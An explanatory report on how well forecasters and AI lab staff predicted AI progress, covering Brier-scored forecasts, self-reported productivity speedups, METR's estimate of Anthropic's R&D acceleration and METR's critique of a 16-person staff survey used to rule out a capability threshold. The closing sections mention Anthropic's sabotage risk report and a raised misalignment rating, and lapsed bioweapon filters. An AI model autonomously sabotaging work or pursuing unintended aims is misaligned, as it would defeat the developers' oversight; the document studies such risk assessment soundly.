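Epoch AI compared twelve-month benchmark forecasts from people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with forecasts from people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the slight lead of the group expecting it later could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

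### A tournament from before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored forecasts from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated improvements in climate technology, so general caution about new technology is unlikely to explain their low AI forecasts. They seem to have misjudged AI in particular.

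The same thing may be happening again in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

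On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast for December, and 84% of the rise that experts expected had already happened. Anthropic's staff presumably knew something about Mythos when the survey opened, so inside information could have helped on this question, but only until METR published.

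### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve one of them, or substantially assist in solving one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, including 57 industry professionals, answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Their median probabilities were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

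AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem within about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI presented a proof by an internal AI system that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. A day later, the Lean community certified that it was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

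One can measure how badly the panel did with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For the median expert's 2030 forecast, the penalty is

(0.20 − 1)² = 0.64

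The most confident quarter of experts gave a probability of at least 50% and scored 0.25 or less, while the most doubtful quarter gave 10% or less and scored at least 0.81. If 2030 had passed without a solution, the median forecast would have scored 0.04.

The median expert's 20% forecast could still have been reasonable despite its penalty of 0.64, because one in five events with that probability should happen. Someone who had said 90% would score 0.01, but this one result favours that person over the median expert by only 4.5 to 1 (0.90 to 0.20). How quickly it happened is more surprising, because a 10% chance by the end of 2027 implies only about a 4% chance in the first year if the chance was the same every month.

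The question may also resolve later than the date of the proof, because Murphy and colleagues specify that the Clay Mathematics Institute must credibly report a solution. If humans found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof and credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The Navier–Stokes proof should qualify more easily, since an AI system produced it.

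The Clay Mathematics Institute, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), describes the Riemann announcement as a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects understanding the proof to be arduous. If the institute hasn't reported a solution by the end of 2027, the 10% forecast for that date will formally score 0.01 instead of 0.81. Some panellists noted that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so their low forecasts partly reflected doubts about the timetable, not about AI.

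Scoring long-range questions early also favours people who expected fast progress. If a forecast gives the chance that something will happen by 2030, it can be scored as soon as the event happens, but if the event doesn't happen, it can't be scored until 2030. Suppose a panel gives a 20% chance to each of ten such events, and two happen in the first year. Only those two forecasts can be scored now, and each has a squared error of 0.64. If the other eight events don't happen by 2030, the average over all ten will be 0.16, and the panel's forecasts will have been perfectly calibrated.

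### What lab executives predicted

Executives rarely state probabilities, and anyone can make them look wise or foolish by choosing which predictions to quote. Fixing the selection rule in advance limits this. The predictions below are well-known ones that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made between January and June 2025. Each concerns something AI would do by a deadline that had passed by December 2026.

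| Date | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sam Altman: in 2025, AI agents may "materially change the output of companies" | December 2025 | Unclear, because Altman set no measure of the change |
| January 2025 | Demis Hassabis: DeepMind is "close to solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, and "We'll see that in the next year or year and a half" | July 2026 | Missed; OpenAI published the first AI solution in September 2026 |
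| March 2025 | Dario Amodei: in three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Wrong for the software industry as a whole |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei: in twelve months, AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Wrong for the software industry as a whole |

None of the four is a clear success. Amodei said in October 2025 that the 90% figure had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. If so, he may have had accurate information about his own company and wrongly assumed that everyone else would soon catch up. An outsider would then have been right to believe him about Anthropic but expect the rest of the industry to take longer.

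How much a failed prediction counts against a forecaster depends on how sure they were. If Amodei was 90% sure that AI would be writing 90% of code by September, his Brier score is 0.81 (lower is better), but if he was 60% sure, it is 0.36. Predictions that use words like "may" are almost impossible to score because they don't give a clear probability.

No list like this is complete, because executives give many interviews and journalists repeat the boldest claims. The results also depend on the rule for choosing forecasts. Including xAI and starting a year earlier would add Elon Musk's March 2024 prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year", which was wrong. In June 2025 Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring "systems that can figure out novel insights", and the new proofs support his prediction. But 2026 isn't over, and counting predictions that come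 true early while leaving out those still pending, such as the forecasts of human-level AI, would bias the results in the executives' favor.

### Inside information or a habit of predicting early

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been closer than superforecasters or the public. One explanation is that the leaders had evidence that outsiders lacked, and outsiders discounted their statements too heavily. Another is that the leaders always predict early dates, and AI happened to advance fast enough to meet some of them.

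A forecaster with real information should be able to tell what will happen soon from what won't. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes the Brier score as rewarding this ability, called resolution, as well as calibration. Suppose three people each forecast ten events. An enthusiast gives every event 80%, and a sceptic gives every event 30%. An informed insider gives 80% to the events that will happen and 30% to those that won't. Their average Brier scores are:

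| | Fast year: 8 of 10 happen | Slow year: 4 of 10 happen |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Sceptic | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Informed insider | 0.05 | 0.07 |

When AI progresses quickly, an enthusiast easily beats a sceptic without knowing anything about the individual events. Only events where progress was slow can distinguish an enthusiast from an insider with real information. The most useful questions are therefore those on which AI did less well than people expected, such as SWE-Bench Verified in 2025. If lab staff forecast a lower score than other people did, that would be evidence that they knew something others didn't. Epoch AI's results don't show which group forecast lower scores.

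Amodei's prediction about code is one of the few public tests of this kind, and it favours the second explanation, at least for software outside Anthropic. But it is only one person's prediction, and other staff might have been more cautious.

Forecasts on the Millennium Prize question provide another test of the first explanation, because AI moved faster than most people expected. If lab staff knew this was coming, they should have given higher probabilities than other experts. Instead, the Forecasting Research Institute found that all categories of experts gave similar forecasts, as did superforecasters and the public. This could mean that industry professionals had no better information than academics, or that a few people at the leading labs did but were outnumbered by industry professionals who didn't.

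On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set a new model to work on all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems, and a week later it announced a proof for the Navier-Stokes problem. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown later said "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Staff with access to one of the most capable models in the world had therefore underestimated it, whereas a fixed habit of predicting advances too early would have led them to overestimate it.

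Hassabis's prediction is the best evidence that inside information can help a forecaster. Murphy and colleagues quote a report that DeepMind had about 20 people working on the Navier–Stokes problem for three years, so he had a specific reason for optimism. Panellists who gave high probabilities often cited his statement, while one who gave a low probability dismissed "bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests". The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

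Panellists who trusted Hassabis were closer to the truth than those who dismissed him. But his knowledge was of DeepMind's project, and a different company's model solved the problem about two months after his deadline. Anyone who believed him for exactly the reason he gave would have been right about the event partly by luck. His statement may still have conveyed something more general, for instance that mathematicians working with AI found the problem less hopeless than outsiders assumed.

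On this record, AI lab executives were more accurate than most outsiders in expecting rapid progress, but their predictions of specific results by specific months were unreliable. A reader in 2025 would have done well to take their general view seriously without planning around their dates. It is much harder to say whether ordinary lab staff deserve extra trust, because nobody has published a scored comparison of their forecasts with those of equally optimistic people who work elsewhere.

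### Independent forecasters moved to earlier dates in 2026

Changes in forecasts can also help show whether insiders learn things first. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 named forecasters and groups who have published dates for when AI will do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than humans. They include Amodei and Hassabis, but most don't run AI labs.

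During 2025, several of the forecasters moved their dates later, including Amodei, Peter Wildeford and the community of the forecasting site Metaculus. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who published a new forecast moved their date earlier. FutureSearch links the change to rapid progress at Anthropic.

LEAP shows a smaller shift in the same direction. Its panellists rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, roughly halving the gap between the two groups. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

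A move to earlier dates isn't evidence that those dates are right. Most forecasters follow the same few companies and read each other's work, so ten revisions may reflect one piece of news. Several of these people had pushed their dates later only months before, and they may do so again if progress slows.

The revisions make it harder to attribute early dates entirely to affiliation bias, since superforecasters have no lab salary to protect. But the revisions don't show that insiders saw the change coming. In 2025 Amodei moved his date later, as outsiders did, when he should have moved it earlier if he knew that progress was about to speed up. But FutureSearch rounds all the forecasts to four dates, so its chart could miss a lead of a few months, and labs may keep new models to themselves for no longer than that.

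## How lab staff estimate the speedup they get from AI

Claims about how much AI speeds up someone's work are easier to check than forecasts, because researchers can time the work with and without AI. A self-reported speedup is a worker's own estimate of how much faster or more productive AI makes them. People inside and outside the labs report large speedups. The best-known experiment comparing these estimates with timed work found them much too high, but it studied programmers outside the labs using early-2025 tools.

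### Developers felt faster but worked more slowly

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run for the testing organisation METR. The researchers paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task.

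The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. On a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, a typical developer would have thought AI brought it down to 80 minutes when it really took 119. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of

119 / 80 ≈ 1.49

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% time saving. The developers recorded the measured times themselves, yet didn't notice that the times contradicted their impression. One likely reason is that they did each task only once, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken with AI if they had done it without, or the reverse.

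Loyalty to an AI company probably doesn't explain the developers' mistake, because METR chose them for their work on open-source projects and they were judging other people's tools. Experts who knew the study's design made the same mistake. Economists, mostly academics, predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. The machine learning experts included staff from leading AI labs, so working on AI doesn't seem to have made the forecasts worse. But 38% is an average, and the lab staff could have forecast differently from the academics in that group.

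### Why the trial doesn't describe today's models

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task times by 18% for the ten developers from the first experiment and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, because the confidence intervals run from a 38% reduction in task time to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

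METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from joining.

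Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 60% of the time on four of them and 10% on the other six. The average saving across all ten is 30%. If the developer keeps the four tasks where AI helps most out of the experiment, the measured saving will be 10%.

The 19% slowdown therefore shouldn't be used as an estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed now. The developers in the first experiment mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, before AI agents were common. They had also worked on their projects for five years on average, so they needed less help than most people would. People may still badly misjudge their own speedup, but nobody knows whether the error is as large with today's tools. Finding out is also getting harder, because fewer people will agree to do half their work without AI as it improves.

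### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They recalled that the gain had been 20% a year earlier. About one in seven said Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

The answers weren't anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may have led staff to exaggerate Claude's benefits. Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to respond. The one count Anthropic had to compare with the answers was the number of code changes each engineer completed per day, which rose by 67% when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. That supports the claim that output rose, but AI can also lead people to split the same work into more changes.

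Staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. If these shares measure output, such tasks made up 0.59 × 0.27, or about 16%, of everything staff produced. Since they were producing 1.5 times as much as they would have without Claude, the extra tasks were worth

1.5 × 0.16 = 0.24

or 24% of their output without AI. That is almost half of the reported 50% gain. Some of these tasks were what staff called nice-to-haves, such as interactive dashboards, so an employee could report their output accurately and still overstate how much more they had achieved.

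Anthropic argues that the slowdown METR measured may not apply to its staff, because they tend not to give Claude the kinds of task that slowed the developers in METR's study. This may be true, but those developers were also free to ignore AI when they thought it wouldn't help, and they still lost time.

The reported gains were much larger by April 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks, reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain, based on a poll of 130 people on Slack. Anthropic wrote that it took the result seriously, but METR (2026) judged that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used to help rule out a capability threshold, gave little evidence about overall risk.

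The same system card put AI's effect on Anthropic's overall rate of progress at "well short of" a doubling. Anthropic had an incentive to make both claims, because a fourfold productivity gain makes the model look useful, while a doubling of progress would have crossed the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Both could still be true, depending on what the staff meant by productivity.

### Four meanings of productivity uplift

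Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected in April 2026 that outsiders couldn't tell what the fourfold figure meant. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he distinguishes four things people might mean by "productivity uplift".

| Meaning | What the number describes |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How much faster everyone would have to work without AI for the company to do as well as it does now |
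| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times more staff of the same kind the company would need without AI to do as well |
| Current work acceleration | How much longer last week's work would have taken without AI |
| Fraction of work done by AI | AI's share of the work, such as the percentage of lines of code it writes |

A company would gain much more from staff who work four times as fast than from four times as many staff, since a larger workforce spends more time coordinating. Current work acceleration can be higher still, because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

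For example, suppose an engineer works 40 hours with AI and produces what would have taken 160 hours without it. The engineer can truthfully report a fourfold speedup. But suppose only 40 of those 160 hours are for tasks the engineer would have done anyway, and the other 120 are for small fixes and dashboards worth a fifth as much per hour. The week's output is then worth

40 + 120 / 5 = 64 ordinary hours

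which makes the engineer 1.6 times as productive, not four times. Nobody in this example is optimistic about Claude or loyal to Anthropic. The whole difference comes from how the engineer understood the question.

Greenblatt's own best guess for serial labour acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, though he had low confidence in both numbers. He thought Anthropic employees who had considered the matter carefully would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he is right about their views, a better question would have removed much of the apparent optimism, but he hadn't surveyed them.

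### How much faster would AI progress be?

Even if staff really did work four times as fast, AI wouldn't improve four times as fast. Researchers need computing power, or compute, to test their ideas, and some progress comes simply from training models with more of it. Greenblatt starts with this rough formula for research progress:

research progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If labour becomes four times as fast and research compute stays the same, research progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and one-third to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Overall progress then speeds up by

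2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

Greenblatt's best guess of a 1.55-fold labour speedup would make progress only about 1.18 times as fast. These estimates depend heavily on the exponents, however. He considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and a fourfold labour speedup would make progress about 1.3 times as fast at the low end of that range and 2.1 times as fast at the high end.

If the fourfold speedup had been real, Greenblatt would have expected AI that can automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one its poll found, or roughly fortyfold, whereas Greenblatt's formula requires only a 5.3-fold uplift. He suggested that the company might be using a different model of AI progress, or might think the poll mostly captured staff's general impressions. If the second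 is true, Anthropic should have said so when it published the number.

Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the eightfold rise in the company's code output, a figure that Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

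8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

Kwa found that the estimated speedup depends little on how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as thinking about what to test, though economists would normally worry about this. If code is a poor substitute, researchers must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much of it, which leaves them more time for everything else.

Kwa is more concerned that AI uses more lines of code than a person would for the same task. Developers in METR's first trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Correcting for that, and assuming that AI speeds up important code less than routine code, reduces the estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa settled on about 2.5 because he doubted that Anthropic's newer code was that much wordier. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

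Kwa's estimate is higher than Greenblatt's and lower than the staff's estimate of a fourfold speedup. Newer models probably explain little of the difference between Kwa's and Greenblatt's estimates, because Greenblatt wrote in April 2026 and Kwa's code figure is for April to June.

### People outside Anthropic also report large gains

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable AI had made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. This gap is roughly what one would expect if people use AI for many tasks that are quick but not very important. For this reason, METR advises AI companies to ask their staff about value.

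Few of these people are likely to have worked at Anthropic, yet their threefold speedup is not far below the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll. Anthropic's staff also had Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public. Much of the fourfold figure may therefore reflect how people in general judge their work with AI, and the better model could explain some of the rest. But the two surveys asked different questions, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so keen users of AI may be overrepresented in its sample.

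Error about oneself and optimism about one's employer could be separated by timing both groups. Suppose outsiders who report a threefold speedup turn out to be twice as fast, so they overestimate by a factor of 1.5. Suppose lab staff report a fourfold speedup and turn out to be 2.2 times as fast, so they overestimate by a factor of about 1.8. Then

1.8 / 1.5 = 1.2

so the lab's staff exaggerate by 20% more than other people do. Only this extra 20% could be affiliation optimism. Treating the whole error as loyalty to the employer would blame the company for a mistake that almost everyone makes.

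Even the extra 20% could have another cause, such as lab staff doing more work where speed is hard to judge. Having the same staff rate a rival's model on similar tasks would help separate loyalty from general enthusiasm about AI or a poor sense of time. Nobody seems to have published timed measurements of lab staff that would allow either comparison.

METR's respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That is close to the speedup developers in METR's first trial believed they were getting at the time, when AI was slowing them down. The two groups did different work, so the later respondents' estimate could be right, but their memories aren't strong evidence for it.

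METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. In two cases it could see public results of the work, and it was confident that both people had overstated the gain. In another case it thought the person had AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, but that the gain was probably in speed or quantity rather than value.

### METR's own staff gave the lowest answers

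METR also surveyed its own employees, who reported smaller gains in value than any other subgroup it studied. This is an affiliation gap at an organisation that evaluates AI rather than selling it. METR is well known for showing that programmers overestimate their speedup, so its employees might be embarrassed to report a huge gain.

METR offers four possible explanations. Its staff may know more about the earlier trial and correct their answers towards the truth, or they may take the trial too seriously and correct too far. They may do different work from other respondents. They may also be less able to switch to tasks where AI would help them most.

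Only the second explanation involves bias. METR leans weakly towards the first, which is the most flattering to its employees, and says it has trouble justifying this beyond the size of the gap. Researchers could test part of the first explanation by telling a random half of outside respondents about the trial before they answer. If that half's answers fell to the level of METR's staff, knowing about the trial would be enough to explain the gap. Timed work would still be needed to show whether the lower answers were more accurate.

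### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

METR later examined evidence from inside Anthropic that outsiders normally can't see, and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

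METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that models from July had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

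The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic had understated its earlier figures, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

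These measure the models, so they don't depend on how productive the staff feel. But they don't directly measure the staff's speedup, because progress can accelerate for other reasons. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

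Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and state its main conclusions. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they haven't seen, just as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's staff.

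METR is more independent of Anthropic than the company's employees are, but not fully independent. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It is unclear whether such pressures would raise or lower the estimate, because rapid progress makes Anthropic look both successful and dangerous.

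The result suggests that some outsiders had become too sceptical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This gives some support to the idea that METR's staff had corrected too far, although their answers were about the value of their own work, not Anthropic's progress.

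### The dispute over research compute

We can use Greenblatt's formula to convert METR's result into an estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. Under the formula, staff would have to work about 4.2 times as fast to produce that gain, if the compute available for research experiments grew no faster than before. The fourfold answer from Anthropic's staff would then look reasonable, at least for the models they were using by autumn.

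Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that condition. Researchers with more ideas and faster coding need more compute to test what they produce, so a sensible company would increase research compute in proportion. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training models, but experiments use compute too. With Greenblatt's exponents, AI would deserve only 55% of the credit that METR gave it, and

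0.55 × 80% = 44%

of the whole acceleration. If labour and research compute both grew by the same factor, a factor of 2.2 would be enough to make progress 1.8 times as fast. Staff who reported a fourfold gain would then have overestimated it by a factor of about 1.8, assuming they meant serial labour acceleration.

Tadepalli's argument depends on what Anthropic should have done, which the company may not have been able to do. Chips are expensive, and any that researchers use for experiments can't train the next model or serve customers. If research compute grew more slowly than Tadepalli assumes, AI deserves more of the credit and the staff's estimate looks more accurate. And if a company buys more compute only because AI has made its researchers faster, it could fairly credit AI with the results of both the extra compute and the faster researchers.

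Figures for Anthropic's research compute before and after October 2025 would show whether its acceleration requires staff who are about four times as fast or only about twice as fast. Public spending figures don't show this. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that total covers more than research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs regularly publish how they divide their compute.

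## Safety self-assessments compared with outside reviews

METR has also reviewed parts of several risk reports that Anthropic has published since October 2025, in which the company argues how dangerous its own models are. Judging the same evidence as Anthropic's staff, METR has mostly agreed with the company's conclusions but has repeatedly found the evidence too weak to support them.

The first of these documents, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The best-documented disagreement a few months later was over a survey of 16 people.

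### Sixteen employees and one threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached one of its capability thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic explains in the model's system card that automated tests could no longer settle this because the model had passed most of them. In one test it made a piece of code run 427 times as fast, and Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300 times. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of technical staff.

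The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (software built around a model to help it work). Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could do it already. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It summarised the result as 0 of 16.

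Anthropic had a good reason to contact several of the five people, who had contradicted themselves, for example by also saying that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. But one of the five never directly answered the original question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would have been accurate to say that, after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't directly answer.

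Anthropic hadn't decided in advance how many people had to say yes for the model to count as crossing the threshold. It expected a model that had crossed it to get many yes answers across most of the company's research areas, so five out of 16 might not have been enough anyway. But without a fixed number, a company can interpret almost any mixed result in its own favour.

Earlier surveys had concentrated on Claude's heaviest users. This survey also included lighter users, because Anthropic was concerned that heavy users might do work that is unusually easy to automate. But people who use a model less may not know what it can do, so the change could have made Opus 4.6 look weaker than it was.

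### What METR thought of the survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) agreed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. But the reviewers found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this, and wrote that they would probably have disagreed if they had seen only that evidence. They relied on METR's own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

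Most of those months came after Anthropic had published its rating. The company was right about the model, but in February it was more confident than its published evidence justified.

METR graded each problem it found. A "significant" problem adds real uncertainty but doesn't overturn the main conclusion, and a "minor" one is very unlikely to affect that conclusion.

| Problem | METR's grade |
|---|---|
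| The lowest answer staff could choose was "below 50%" | Significant |
| People are poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Anthropic assumed, without arguing for it, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research before it fully automates it | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Significant |
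| Anthropic questioned only the staff whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |

The complaint about the missing answer appears only in METR's original review. METR wrote an updated version without it because Anthropic was expected to correct its summary, but METR recommends reading the original.

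The most serious fault may be that the lowest answer was "unlikely". All 16 people would have chosen it even if each had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, so a company can't conclude from that answer alone that the risk is "very low".

The sample was also too small to show what the rest of the staff thought. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and had all clearly said no, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the share of staff who would have said yes is

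1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

or 17%. One person can also move an average a long way. Anthropic reported that the same survey's estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. If all 16 gave an estimate, leaving out the highest would lower the mean to about 115%.

Contacting only the five who gave high answers could bias the result even if nobody pressured them. Suppose four of the five had misunderstood the question, and so had two of the eleven who said no. Checking only the five would leave one yes, while checking everyone would leave three. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pushed people hard. But it pointed out that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

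Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Someone who wanted to be helpful could easily tell which answer the company expected.

A rough calculation shows how little such a survey can establish. Suppose an outsider starts with a 10% chance that the model meets the threshold. If it doesn't, a survey like this would produce the reported result perhaps 95% of the time. If it does, the wording and follow-ups might still produce that result 40% of the time. The outsider should then revise the chance to

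(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5%. To bring it down to 1%, the survey would have to miss a model that met the threshold no more than about 9% of the time. Nobody knows how often it would.

METR's other objections were to the argument built on the survey. If AI ran all the experiments while people still chose what to study, no researcher's job would be fully automated, but AI progress could become much faster, with many of the same dangers. Anthropic would have missed this even if every answer in the survey had been correct.

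### Two descriptions of the same model

Anthropic expressed different levels of confidence in two of its documents. In the system card, it called its case for ruling out the threshold weaker than for any earlier model. It described "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult", and thought it highly probable that near-future models could cross the threshold. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), it wrote that Opus 4.6 was "far from being able to fully automate" research in important fields, and rated the risk "very low".

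The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. Automating a whole field is harder than replacing one junior researcher, so a model could be close to replacing the researcher and still far from automating the field. But the main evidence for both statements was the survey, which was only about the junior researcher. Someone who read only the risk report would have missed most of the doubt that Anthropic's staff had expressed in the system card.

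METR didn't find this problem everywhere. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a companion document on the same model, says that Anthropic generally represented its evidence clearly.

### The August ratings

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering models up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". Most press coverage led with that rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company that only wanted to look safe would have had little reason to raise the rating.

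The Next Web considers a correction in the same document more serious. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons, but the filters were off for contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The February report therefore listed them among the company's protections despite a large gap in their coverage. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively worsened its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

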